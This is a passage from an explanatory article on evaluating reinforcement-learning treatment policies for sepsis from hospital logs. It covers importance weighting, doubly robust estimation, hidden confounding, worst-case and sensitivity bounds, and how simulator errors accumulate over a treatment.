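Suppose doctors give a drug to one patient in four, and the new policy would give it to everyone. The regression predicts 80% survival with the drug, but the true rate is 70%. An untreated patient contributes the prediction, 0.8. A treated patient contributes the prediction plus the prediction error times a weight of 4, which is $0.8+4(1-0.8)=1.6$ for a survivor and $0.8+4(0-0.8)=-2.4$ for a patient who dies. These contributions average 0.70, so the weights have corrected the regression. The average would also be right if the regression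 were right and the weights wrong. For longer treatments, the evaluator applies the same correction at each step, working backwards from the last.

This protects against an error in either component, but not in both. When survival depends largely on chance, even a good regression reduces the variance only partly, because large weights still magnify the randomness. Thomas and Brunskill introduced a weighted version that accepts a little bias to reduce the variance further, and a method called MAGIC that blends it with a purely model-based estimate. In their simulations, these methods often had mean squared errors orders of magnitude lower than earlier methods. A researcher can find out the policy's true value in a simulation, but a hospital log doesn't contain it.

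### What happened with 3,855 sepsis patients

Gottesman and colleagues tried these methods on hospital records. They grouped the conditions of 19,275 sepsis patients into 750 states. They then randomly split the patients 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and scoring it on the remaining 3,855. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death.

The unweighted estimators, including the doubly robust one, gave values that were wrong by many orders of magnitude. The weighted estimators gave believable values, but Gottesman and colleagues caution that errors this large in the unweighted estimators are a reason to distrust the weighted ones too.

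They then compared the learned policy with the physicians' policy, choosing treatments at random, and never treating anyone. Under the weighted doubly robust estimator, the learned policy appeared better than the physicians' policy. But this estimator relies partly on a fitted model that was too optimistic, and the estimates for all four policies had similar medians and mostly wide spreads. Under weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no such model, the learned policy no longer appeared better, and never treating anyone seemed best.

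This is because, on average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy, and those patients were unusual. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 overall. A short stay gives doctors fewer chances to disagree with the policy, so the patients whose treatment matched it were mostly those who left intensive care or died early. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients, with an average stay of 6 steps.

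Gottesman and colleagues call the number of non-zero weights the effective sample size. A more common definition also takes account of how unequal the weights are:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If ten patients have non-zero weights, but one has a weight of 100 and the others 1 each, the effective sample size is about 1.2. As one remedy, Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that recommend several treatments with different probabilities, which gives more patients a non-zero weight. But if the policy gives its alternatives only tiny probabilities, most of the new weights will be tiny too, and the estimate will still depend on the same few patients.

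### Why never treating anyone scored best

As with the AI Clinician's no-drug policy, only untreated patients counted toward the score, and they were at lower risk to begin with. Importance weights are supposed to correct for this by giving a very large weight to any severely ill patient who went untreated. The correction fails because the log contains hardly any such patients.

In a hypothetical group of 3,855 patients, one in ten is mildly ill and the rest are severely ill. At each of 13 steps, doctors leave a mildly ill patient untreated 90% of the time and a severely ill one 20% of the time. A severely ill patient has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of going untreated at every step, but about 98 mildly ill patients will. If 95% of these 98 survive, weighted importance sampling will give the never-treat policy a survival rate of about 95%, even if that policy would kill every severely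 ill patient.

The usual error bars would not reveal the problem, because bootstrapping would resample the same 98 mildly ill patients and produce an interval of roughly 91% to 99%. The average weight is more informative, since it should be close to 1 over all patients. Here it would be about 0.1, because nine tenths of the population has no counterpart among the matching patients.

### U-shaped mortality curves

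Some researchers avoid weights by plotting mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended, as in the AI Clinician study. They take a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero as a sign that the recommendations are good.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the curves for their learned policy and found the expected U shape. They also found U shapes for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, they couldn't tell the three policies apart.

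For the never-treat policy, the gap is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap whatever the drug does. The other policies give similar curves because the researchers grouped doses into one category for no drug and four containing equal numbers of recorded doses. Since most recorded doses were small and a few were very large, the typical dose in every category but the highest was close to zero on the scale of the plot. Unless a policy recommended the highest category, its curve was almost a copy of the never-treat curve. So a U shape is not evidence that following the policy would save lives.

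### Estimating what the doctors would have done

Importance weights divide by the behaviour policy's probability of each logged action, but nobody knows exactly how likely a doctor was to choose a given dose. Evaluators estimate this probability from the log, and small errors multiply across steps. If the true probability is 0.70 at each of 13 steps and the estimate is 0.64, the final weight is about 3.2 times too large. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes an error that all patients share, but not one that varies between patients.

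*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect in a simple 15-step navigation task. An average error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could make the estimate of the policy's value wrong by more than 50%. The paper also checked, on the sepsis records, whether estimated probabilities were *calibrated*, meaning that doctors choose an action about 20% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 0.2. A neural network did worst for the sickest patients, for whom there are fewest records. Its average distance from the reference probabilities was 0.43 for the sickest patients and 0.21 for the least sick, on a scale where 1 is complete disagreement. A simpler method, which looks up what doctors did for the most similar patients, had average distances of 0.20 and 0.13. The comparison somewhat favours the simpler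 method, because the reference probabilities also came from looking up similar patients.

Raghu and colleagues also checked value estimates against a known answer. They split the patients into two groups, treated the doctors' decisions in the first group as the "new" policy, estimated its value from the second group, and compared the estimate with the actual outcomes in the first group. When they split the patients at random, weighted importance sampling had a mean squared error of 2.48 with the simpler method and 4.04 with the neural network. With a weighted doubly robust estimator, the choice between the two methods made almost no difference because the regression part dominated. The test is useful, but it covers only policies that doctors already follow.

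*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that estimating the behaviour policy from the same data used for the evaluation often gave smaller errors than using the true probabilities. Suppose the true probability of treatment is 25% but, by chance, 30 of 100 patients received it. The estimated probability of 0.30 gives each treated patient a weight of 3.3 instead of 4, which corrects for the surplus. Estimation becomes a problem when the model of the behaviour policy is systematically wrong for some patients.

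Recalibrating such a model may not help. When Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, recalibrated a neural network fitted to sepsis records, more of its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and the largest importance weights grew even larger. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) got better results by instead calibrating weights based on how often each policy reaches a given state and action. Average error in policy value fell from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL, a standard benchmark, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on a pole-balancing task. It is not yet known whether the method would bring a similar gain on hospital records.

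### The best of many noisy scores

Researchers usually train and score many policies, then report the one that scores best, as the AI Clinician's developers did. That policy's score is probably high partly by luck.

In the example with 37 matching patients, the typical error was 6.6 percentage points. If 500 policies were all equally good and their estimates had independent errors of that size, the highest estimate would be about 20 points above the truth, or about 10 points with only ten policies. Researchers often score their candidates on overlapping patients, which makes the errors similar and reduces the inflation. But policies that match the fewest patients have the noisiest scores, so they are more likely to come first by luck.

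The candidates can recommend very different treatments. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' conditions into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated this four times, changing only the random start of the sorting algorithm. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original fell to 14%. The AI Clinician's candidates also came from different groupings, so picking the one with the best score may have determined much of the treatment advice.

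An evaluator can remove this inflation by scoring the chosen policy once more on patients whose records were not used to learn or choose it. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* states that importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator are unbiased only if the policy does not depend on the records used to score it. But using new patients doesn't solve the other problems, and a policy that matches few patients in one sample will probably match few in the next.

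### When random policies win

Luo and colleagues tested how much a policy's ranking depends on the scoring method. They compared ten policies on sepsis records, using nine measures, three reward schemes, 13 patient groups and five random seeds, in 17,550 evaluation runs. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning and one imitated doctors. The other five were deliberately crude. One chose treatments at random, one gave no drugs, one gave the maximum dose of both drugs, one alternated between no drugs and the maximum, and one picked each treatment as often as doctors had used it overall, without looking at the patient.

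One reward scheme subtracted points at every step according to a standard early-warning score, and one more point if the patient died. With this reward, the clinicians' recorded average was −4.39, where higher is better. Weighted importance sampling gave −3.84 to choosing at random, −3.79 to the best reinforcement learning policy, and −3.78, the highest score, to a policy that ignored the patient and copied overall treatment frequencies.

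The doubly robust estimates were stranger, putting all ten policies between −1.55 and −0.14, far above the clinicians, and giving −0.19 to the policy of maximum doses for everyone. This may be partly because Luo and colleagues trained the regression to predict outcomes if doctors took over after the first action, not if the new policy continued. They blame errors in both the regression and the estimated behaviour policy, whereas the method is designed to tolerate errors in either one only if the other is accurate.

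The best-scoring method also changed with the reward. One reinforcement learning algorithm won most often with the early-warning reward and another with a reward for survival alone, while imitating doctors beat all of them with a reward based on organ failure. With the survival reward, the reinforcement learning policies generally beat the crude ones. These results show that a favourable score from one estimator, with one reward, is weak evidence that reinforcement learning has improved sepsis care. It may still be able to, since Luo and colleagues used very simple models and a single dataset.

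### Two estimators, opposite conclusions

Some studies now report two estimators. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) used 2,531 intensive care admissions in Korea to learn a policy for dosing a sedative, and also tested it on 274 admissions from another country. A higher policy value means less delirium.

| Records | Method | Clinicians | Learned policy | Random policy |
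|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fitted Q evaluation | −0.051 | 0.390 | 0.137 |
| Original | Weighted importance sampling | 0.283 | −0.475 | −0.111 |
| Outside | Fitted Q evaluation | −0.436 | 0.186 | −0.539 |
| Outside | Weighted importance sampling | −0.251 | 0.923 | −0.226 |

On the original records, fitted Q evaluation scored the learned policy well above the clinicians, while importance sampling scored it well below them. The importance-sampling estimate had an effective sample size of 3.33 admissions and a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to 1.2, so it is almost uninformative. Fitted Q evaluation's much narrower interval, 0.361 to 0.420, is not a good reason to trust it, because the method also scored random dosing above the clinicians.

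Another reason for doubt is that the two methods disagree about the value of the clinicians' own decisions, even though the log contains the results of those decisions. Fitted Q evaluation gave −0.051 (interval −0.077 to −0.025), and importance sampling gave 0.283 (interval 0.249 to 0.313). At least one of these narrow intervals must be wrong. The error is more likely in fitted Q evaluation, because its values for the clinicians ranged from −0.57 to 0.44 across five subsets of the original records, while the importance-sampling values stayed between 0.27 and 0.29.

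On the outside records, both methods favoured the learned policy, but the importance-sampling result came from an effective sample of eight admissions. Lee and colleagues take the results as support for the policy but say it needs further off-policy evaluation.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* reports the same disagreement among policies scored on 500 held-out patients. A random policy had a negative value by the doubly robust method and a positive one by fitted Q evaluation. The paper's main language-model policy was the only one to beat the clinicians by both methods, with a doubly robust advantage of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Agreement between the methods is better evidence than a single estimate. But the effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from the estimated behaviour policy,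 and a doubly robust estimate with little usable data relies heavily on its regression, so the two methods can agree because they share a mistake.

### Which checks help, and what they miss

Gottesman and colleagues recommend that evaluators always examine the distribution of the importance weights and consider only policies similar to what physicians already do. Luo and colleagues add that every study should also score crude policies and a policy that imitates doctors. If a method ranks random treatment above the clinicians, nobody should trust its score for the learned policy. Luo and colleagues also advise reporting results separately for different groups of patients, because an overall average can hide harm to one group. These checks, along with a second estimator and a final test on patients whose data has not been used before, take little effort and would have exposed most of the failures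 described here.

Reporting how much of a result comes from the data also helps. In the *ICU-Sepsis* simulator, a random policy does about as well as the clinicians, partly because the simulator gives rare actions the average effect of common ones. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) recalculates the values with a rule that ends the episode when a policy takes a rare action. The random policy's value falls from 0.780 to 0.008, and the clinicians' from 0.782 to 0.416. The paper proposes reporting the interval between the values under the two rules, and calling one policy better only if its lowest value exceeds the other's highest. The intervals for the clinicians and the random policy overlap, so by this standard the benchmark can't show that either is better.

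Passing these checks does not prove that a policy is safe. The 98 untreated patients in the earlier example all have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 98, which looks adequate even though the sample includes no severely ill patients. A method may also rank random treatment correctly, because random treatment is obviously bad, yet overrate a policy that makes mistakes in only a few states.

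The checks also do not show why doctors acted as they did. When a dying patient is moved to comfort care, doctors may withdraw vasopressors, and a policy trained on the records can learn to withdraw them from patients who might have lived. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) calls this "toxic mimicry", and the study's conference abstract, published by the American Medical Informatics Association, states that fitted Q evaluation cannot detect it. More patients and less extreme weights would not help if the log omits the decision to move to comfort care.

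## What if the logged decisions depended on something nobody recorded?

The unrecorded move to comfort care is an example of hidden confounding, because it affected both treatment and survival. Hospital records have many such gaps. Clinicians act on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, but hospitals rarely store this as usable data (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020, *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*). Emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital either. If one of them has undiagnosed heart failure, doctors may recognise the sepsis and start antibiotics late. The log will then show late antibiotics and perhaps a death, but not the heart failure.

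Hidden confounding can make an evaluation wrong even when the log has plenty of matching patients for every action.

### A worked example

Suppose a log covers 1,000 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill, but nobody recorded which were which. The clinicians could see the difference, and they treated 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. Severe patients have a 60% chance of dying without treatment and a 40% chance with it. For mild patients, the chances are 10% and 5%. The treatment therefore helps both groups. The expected numbers are:

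| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 180 | 50 | 30 |
| Mild | 50 | 2.5 | 450 | 45 |
| All patients | 500 | 182.5 (36.5%) | 500 | 75 (15%) |

An evaluator can see only the bottom row, where treated patients die more than twice as often as untreated ones because most treated patients were severely ill. Hidden confounding makes a helpful treatment look harmful here, whereas in the earlier driving example it made hard braking look safer than it was.

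A simulator fitted by counting will give each treated patient a 36.5% chance of dying and each untreated patient a 15% chance. Under the clinicians' own policy, which treats half the patients, it predicts 25.75% mortality, exactly as in the log. It will also predict mortality correctly for new patients, as long as the same clinicians choose the treatments. But it predicts 15% mortality if no one is treated, when the true rate is 35%, and 36.5% if everyone is treated, when the true rate is 22.5%. A learning algorithm that minimized deaths in this simulator would choose never to treat, which would raise actual deaths from about 258 to 350 per 1,000 patients.

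Importance weighting gives the same wrong estimate of 15%. Since nothing in the log distinguishes the patients, they all have an estimated 50% probability of going untreated. Under the never-treat policy, each untreated patient therefore has a weight of 2, and the 75 deaths count as 150. If the log included severity, the 50 untreated severe patients would each have a weight of 10 and the 450 untreated mild ones a weight of 1.11. Their 30 and 45 deaths would then count as 300 and 50, giving the correct 35%. Doubly robust estimation doesn't help, because the missing severity makes both the regression and the weights wrong.

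The usual checks would not reveal the problem, because the average weight is exactly 1 and the effective sample size is 500. More data would not help either. With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for never treating runs from about 12% to 18%, and with a million it runs from 14.9% to 15.1%, so a larger log only narrows the interval around the wrong answer. An evaluator might suspect a problem because never treating appears to beat the clinicians, but only if they already had reason to believe that the treatment works.

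### A simulated sepsis ward

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) deliberately produced this kind of error, using a simple sepsis simulator to stand in for the real world. Its patients have four vital signs, and one in five has diabetes, which makes their blood glucose fluctuate more. Doctors can give antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. Patients go home once all four vital signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, which gives a reward of 1. They die if three vital signs are abnormal at once, which gives a reward of −1.

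Oberst and Sontag generated a log of 1,000 simulated patients treated by a near-optimal policy with access to every variable. They then deleted glucose and diabetes from the log, fitted a second simulator to the remaining data, and learned a policy in it. As a precaution, they made any action missing from the log fatal in the fitted simulator, and confirmed that the learned policy never took one.

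Over 100 repetitions, the fitted simulator gave the learned policy an average value of 0.81, compared with 0.31 for the policy that generated the log. The learned policy's true value was −0.27. Weighted importance sampling on separate patients gave 0.32, but the estimates ranged so widely (from −0.92 to 0.99) that they were of little use.

The missing glucose readings explain one of the policy's mistakes. Most patients whose other three vital signs were normal also had normal glucose, so in the log they usually went home when treatment stopped. The fitted simulator therefore predicted a quick discharge for all such patients, so the learned policy would stop treating a patient even if their glucose was dangerously low.

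But hidden confounding was not the only cause of the overestimate. When Oberst and Sontag repeated the experiment with nothing hidden, the fitted simulator still predicted 0.58 for a policy whose true value was −0.19. They say it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed, because restoring the hidden variables also increases the number of states from 144 to 1,440, leaving fewer records per state.

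One proposed check could find some of these errors. For each patient who died, the evaluator uses the fitted simulator to estimate what would have happened under the new policy. In about 10% of the records, the patient died but the simulator predicts survival. Clinicians can read those patients' charts and judge whether survival was plausible. The check can work if the missing factor is in the chart, as glucose would be, but not if nobody wrote it down.

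### What a log cannot determine

At a second hypothetical hospital, clinicians decide whom to treat by tossing a coin, and the treatment really is harmful, with 36.5% of patients dying with it and 15% without it. This hospital's log would look the same as the first one's, with 500 treated patients, 500 untreated ones and the same death rates. Any method that uses only the log must give the same answer for both hospitals, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

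Cornish and colleagues state the general result, which is well known in causal inference. If there is any chance that the logged decision-makers deviated from a given sequence of actions, then even an infinitely large log does not determine the outcomes of that sequence without further assumptions. Nobody can therefore certify a simulator as interventionally correct from the log alone, although a log can sometimes prove a simulator wrong.

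Evaluators usually also assume that there is no hidden confounding, meaning that each action depended only on information in the log, plus perhaps some randomness unrelated to the patient. Under that assumption, an evaluator would conclude from the first hospital's log that treatment is harmful. The evaluator can't use the log to check the assumption, because the second hospital has an identical log and the assumption holds there. Cornish and colleagues say the assumption will rarely hold for typical datasets.

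### Worst-case bounds

Without that assumption, the log still narrows the range of possible answers. The econometrician Charles Manski showed in 1990 how to calculate this range. For the never-treat policy, the evaluator starts with the 500 patients who went untreated, of whom 75 died. If the other 500 had also gone untreated, anywhere from none to all of them might have died. Mortality under this policy is therefore between 75 and 575 deaths per 1,000, or 7.5% to 57.5%. The same reasoning gives 18.25% to 68.25% for treating everyone.

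In general, let $Y(a)$ be the outcome a patient would have under action $a$, $A$ the action the patient actually received, and $y_{\text{lo}}$ and $y_{\text{up}}$ the lowest and highest possible outcomes. Then

$$P(A=a)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=a]+P(A\neq a)\,y_{\text{lo}}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[Y(a)]\;\le\;P(A=a)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=a]+P(A\neq a)\,y_{\text{up}}$$

The two ends of the interval differ only in the outcomes assumed for patients who received a different action from the one the policy would choose. If death scores 1 and survival 0, the interval's width equals the share of those patients, which is 50% for both policies in the example. Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow such bounds without further assumptions, because for each end there is a possible world that would produce the same log and in which the policy's true value lies at that end.

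The bounds can rule out some safety claims. For instance, treating everyone in this population can't bring mortality below 10%, because more than 18% of all the patients were treated and died. But the bounds can never show which of two actions is better, because the range for the difference between them always includes zero, however many patients the log contains. In the example, mortality could be anywhere from 39 percentage points lower to 61 points higher if everyone were treated than if no one were.

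Worst-case bounds are most useful for an action that clinicians almost always took. If 98% of patients received it, the interval for the probability of an outcome is two percentage points wide. Over a long treatment, hardly any patients receive a given sequence of actions from start to finish, so the interval covers nearly every possible value unless the evaluator also uses what clinicians observed along the way.

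### Limiting the hidden factor

The worst case in Manski's bounds is often implausible, since it requires that every treated patient would have died without treatment. *Sensitivity analysis* instead assumes a limit on how much the hidden factor could have influenced the clinicians, and calculates which policy values remain possible.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, express the limit as a number $\Gamma$ of at least 1. It restricts how far the odds of an action, for a patient with recorded state $s$ and hidden factor $u$, can differ from the odds calculated from the recorded state alone:

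$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\pi_\beta(a\mid s,u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_\beta(a\mid s,u)\big)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big)}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

If $\Gamma=1$, the hidden factor had no influence. In the example, the odds of treatment appear to be 1:1 for everybody. With $\Gamma=2$, any patient's true odds could be anywhere from 1:2 to 2:1. An untreated patient's weight is 1 plus their odds of treatment, so it could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3 instead of exactly 2. Mortality under the never-treat policy is highest if all 75 patients who died get a weight of 3 and the survivors get less, so that the weights still add up to 1,000. That makes 225 deaths, or 22.5%. Mortality is lowest, at 11.25%, if the patients who died get a weight of 1.5.

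| Limit on the hidden factor | Mortality if nobody is treated | Mortality if everybody is treated |
|---|---|---|
| $\Gamma=1$ | 15% | 36.5% |
| $\Gamma=2$ | 11.3% to 22.5% | 27.4% to 52.4% |
| $\Gamma=9$ | 8.3% to 52.8% | 20.3% to 64.7% |
| No limit | 7.5% to 57.5% | 18.25% to 68.25% |
| Truth | 35% | 22.5% |

With $\Gamma=2$, both intervals miss the truth and they don't overlap, so an evaluator would conclude that never treating is better even after allowing for some hidden confounding. The intervals start to overlap at a $\Gamma$ of about 2.4. The true $\Gamma$ in the example is 9, because the odds that clinicians treated a severe patient were 9 to 1. The method is therefore reliable only if the chosen limit on $\Gamma$ is high enough, and Taufiq (2024) warns in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* that it may be impossible to verify that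 limit from the log alone.

Namkoong and colleagues suggest choosing $\Gamma$ with the help of the doctors who made the decisions. An evaluator can also report the value of $\Gamma$ at which the conclusion would change, and leave readers to judge whether confounding that strong is plausible. To judge this, readers need to check how $\Gamma$ is defined. Namkoong and colleagues define it as the ratio between the odds of treatment at two values of the hidden factor. In the example, $\Gamma$ is then 81, because the odds of treatment are 9 to 1 for severely ill patients and 1 to 9 for mildly ill ones.

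Such an analysis would have been useful in studying hormone therapy for menopause. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, studied the therapy by observing women who had chosen it and by running a randomised trial. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, recount that the observational study showed 40–50% less coronary heart disease among women taking hormones. In the trial, researchers had to stop the hormone treatment early because it dangerously increased the disease. *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (2018) reanalyses a subset of the observational data, in which the therapy appeared significantly beneficial for women aged 62 to 73. With a $\Gamma$ of only 1.22, the bounds on the effect included zero for nearly all the women.

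Developers can also build the assumed limit on confounding into the learning. Kallus and Zhou (2018) do this for a single treatment decision, choosing the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as treating nobody. With enough data, the chosen policy should do no worse than the baseline, provided the real confounding is within the limit.

### When there are many decisions

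A small amount of confounding at each step can add up to a large error. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which the treatment has no effect. Suppose half of all patients will recover whatever the doctors do. At each step, doctors give the drug with a probability of 59% to patients who will recover and 41% to those who won't, which is a $\Gamma$ of 2 by their definition. After one decision, 59% of treated patients recover. Among patients who received the drug at 13 steps in a row, 99% recover, so an evaluator would estimate a 99% recovery rate for a policy of always giving it, when the true rate is 50%. Researchers who want informative bounds for long treatments must therefore restrict the hidden factor in some other way as well as limiting $\Gamma$.

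Namkoong and colleagues assume that the unrecorded factor affected only one decision, and that the evaluator knows which one. Their example is the choice to give antibiotics when a sepsis patient arrives. They assume the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. They tested their bounds in Oberst and Sontag's simulator, with treatments of up to five steps, by comparing two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. When the true $\Gamma$ was 5, the bounds correctly showed that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplies or divides each patient's weight by $\Gamma$, showed this only up to 1.75.

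In another of their simulations, about speech therapy for children with autism, ordinary off-policy evaluation ranked the worse of two programmes higher. The new bounds showed that hidden confounding could explain that programme's apparent advantage. The results are encouraging, but the researchers had built the simulations to satisfy their assumption. That assumption is harder to believe for fluid and vasopressor doses, which doctors reconsider every few hours while looking at the patient. The method also relies on importance weights, and beyond about ten steps too few patients' treatments matched the policy being evaluated.

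Kallus and Zhou's 2020 method allows hidden confounding at every step of an indefinitely long process, but assumes that past actions did not influence the hidden factor. This could be true of a patient's income, or of something that varies at random from step to step. It would be false for unrecorded fluid in the lungs, because earlier doses of fluid help cause it. They tested the method on two small artificial problems, a random walk and a nine-square grid with a hidden wind. In the random walk, the bounds contained the true value when $\Gamma$ was 3, the amount of confounding they had built in. They recommend using such an analysis to decide whether to collect more data or run a randomised trial, not to replace one.

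Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, place the limit on the patient's response instead of the doctors' choices. Their number $\Lambda$ says how far the true probability of moving to any next state can differ from the probability in the log:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\;\le\;\frac{T_{\text{true}}(s'\mid s,a)}{T_{\text{log}}(s'\mid s,a)}\;\le\;\Lambda$$

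In the worked example, the true mortality without treatment is 35% and the logged figure is 15%, so $\Lambda$ would have to be at least 2.33 to include the true figure. To find the worst case over many steps, the method makes bad next states as likely as $\Lambda$ allows at each step. With $\Lambda=2$, the worst-case value of what follows an action is half the ordinary average plus half the average over the worst third of next states. The same calculation also covers changes in the real process since the log was made.

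Bennett and colleagues also provide confidence intervals for the bounds, so an evaluator can allow for limited data as well as confounding. In a synthetic test with 20,000 recorded steps and values of $\Lambda$ from 1 to 8, their estimator came closer to the true worst case than two simpler ones. The test measured how well the estimators calculate the worst case for a given $\Lambda$, but an evaluator still has to choose $\Lambda$ and cannot check the choice. The method also assumes that the hidden factor is independent from one step to the next, so it doesn't cover lasting traits such as the severity of an illness.

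### What removes the problem

Randomising actions removes hidden confounding even if nobody has identified the hidden factor. If the clinicians in the example had tossed a coin for each patient, the treated and untreated groups would each have contained about 250 severe and 250 mild patients. Mortality would have been 22.5% with treatment and 35% without it, and a simulator fitted by counting would have been right about both policies. The log would still have contained 500 treated and 500 untreated patients, with no record of severity.

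The probabilities don't have to be equal. Clinicians could treat 80% of patients with low blood pressure and 30% of the others, as long as the probability depends only on what they record. But if they ignore the coin when a patient looks especially ill, the confounding returns. Patients who refuse their assigned treatment or drop out of the study can cause similar problems.

The other solution is to use a log from a decision-maker whose every input was recorded. A computer program that chooses doses from stored measurements can meet this condition, whereas a doctor usually can't, because the doctor also sees the patient. But Namkoong and colleagues point out that even automated systems at technology companies often depend on information that nobody logs. It may help to measure something related to the hidden factor, such as a nurse's impression of how ill the patient is, though Taufiq notes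 that the available measurements often don't meet the conditions for recovering the true effect.

Complete records don't guarantee coverage either. If a program treats every severe patient and no mild ones, it has no hidden inputs, but its log can't show how many severe patients would survive without treatment. To learn that, the program must sometimes choose at random, which is much easier to justify on a news website than in intensive care.

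## What does fitting a simulator to the log add, and how does a policy exploit its errors?

Poor coverage and hidden confounding affect a simulator fitted to the log as much as they affect weighting. Developers still build simulators because simulators make better use of the records and let a learning algorithm try its policy on millions of simulated patients. But all those attempts also give the algorithm many chances to find treatments that work only in the simulator.

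### From a table of counts to a neural network

The simplest simulator fitted to data is a table of transition probabilities. Choudhary and colleagues' table has 17,900 rows, one for each state-action pair. Their log contains about 225,000 steps, an average of fewer than 13 per row. Doctors use some treatments far more than others, so many rows have much less data than that.

A table also treats everyone in a state alike, whatever happened to them earlier. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 404 pairs of patients receiving support for one organ, such as mechanical ventilation. In each pair, one patient had just started support and the other had just stepped down from support for two organs. Those who had just started were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be off all support within 24 hours. Simulators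 that used only the current level of support, its duration and the time since admission predicted no difference, while a neural network that used the patient's history predicted 6.4 points.

Neural-network simulators take a patient's recent measurements and treatments, plus a proposed action, and predict the next measurements. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and Singh, 2018) trained one to predict how a sepsis patient's condition would change over the next four hours. *Sepsis World Model* (Kiani, Wang and Xu, 2019) used separate networks to predict the next state, whether the stay would end, and whether the patient would survive. Its best state network predicts a range of possible values instead of a single one. If a patient's oxygen level is equally likely to rise or fall sharply, the single prediction with the smallest average squared error is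 no change, even though the level will change.

To score a policy, the evaluator starts from a real patient's first recorded state, lets the policy choose an action, draws the next state from the simulator, and repeats until the stay ends. The estimated policy value is the average total reward over many simulated patients.

### More from the same records

In the earlier example with 70% agreement at each step, only about 37 of 3,855 patients match the policy throughout. But about 35,000 of their 50,000 steps match it, and a simulator can learn from all of them. Its estimates therefore vary less. When Gottesman and colleagues split their sepsis patients in 50 different ways, the model-based estimates varied much less than the importance-sampling ones. An evaluator can also see when simulated patients deteriorate and get an estimate for any policy, however much it differs from the doctors'.

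Running more simulations gives a more precise estimate of outcomes in the simulator, but it doesn't reduce the errors in the simulator's fitted probabilities. Li and colleagues cut the random error from simulation to a quarter by generating 16 futures for each patient instead of one.

### Where the answers come from when data are scarce

If the log contains few examples of an action, the simulator has to rely on an assumption to predict its effect. In a tabular simulator, the developers make that assumption explicitly. For the same untried dose, Choudhary and colleagues' rule predicts the average effect of common treatments, while Oberst and Sontag's predicts death, and the log doesn't support either prediction.

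In a neural network, the assumption is harder to see because it depends on the network's structure and training. Linear regression, which Raghu and colleagues also tried, assumes in its basic form that each extra unit of a drug has the same effect, so it will extend a trend from ordinary doses to a dose ten times as large.

Gottesman and colleagues found that policies learned by relying on such guesses tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died. The log had no data on similar patients who went untreated, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment above the options with recorded bad outcomes.

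### How small errors add up

Even a simulator with small errors at each step can be far off by the end of a long treatment. One measure of the error at a single step is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any set $B$ of next states:

$$\mathrm{TV}(s,a)=\max_{B}\big|\hat T(B\mid s,a)-T(B\mid s,a)\big|$$

Suppose this is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action that can occur under the policy. It is then mathematically possible to pair each real next state with a simulated one so that the two differ with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. Start a real patient and a simulated copy in the same state. As long as they remain in the same state, the policy can give them the same treatment, and the chance that they separate at the next step is at most $\varepsilon$. An event $E$, such as death within $T$ steps, can happen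 to one and not the other only if they have separated by then. So

$$\big|\hat P_\pi(E)-P_\pi(E)\big|\;\le\;1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\;\le\;T\varepsilon$$

With 13 steps and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the simulated probability can be wrong by up to about 13 percentage points (12.2 by the tighter formula). If the simulator predicts 15% mortality, the true rate could be between about 3% and 27% by the tighter formula.

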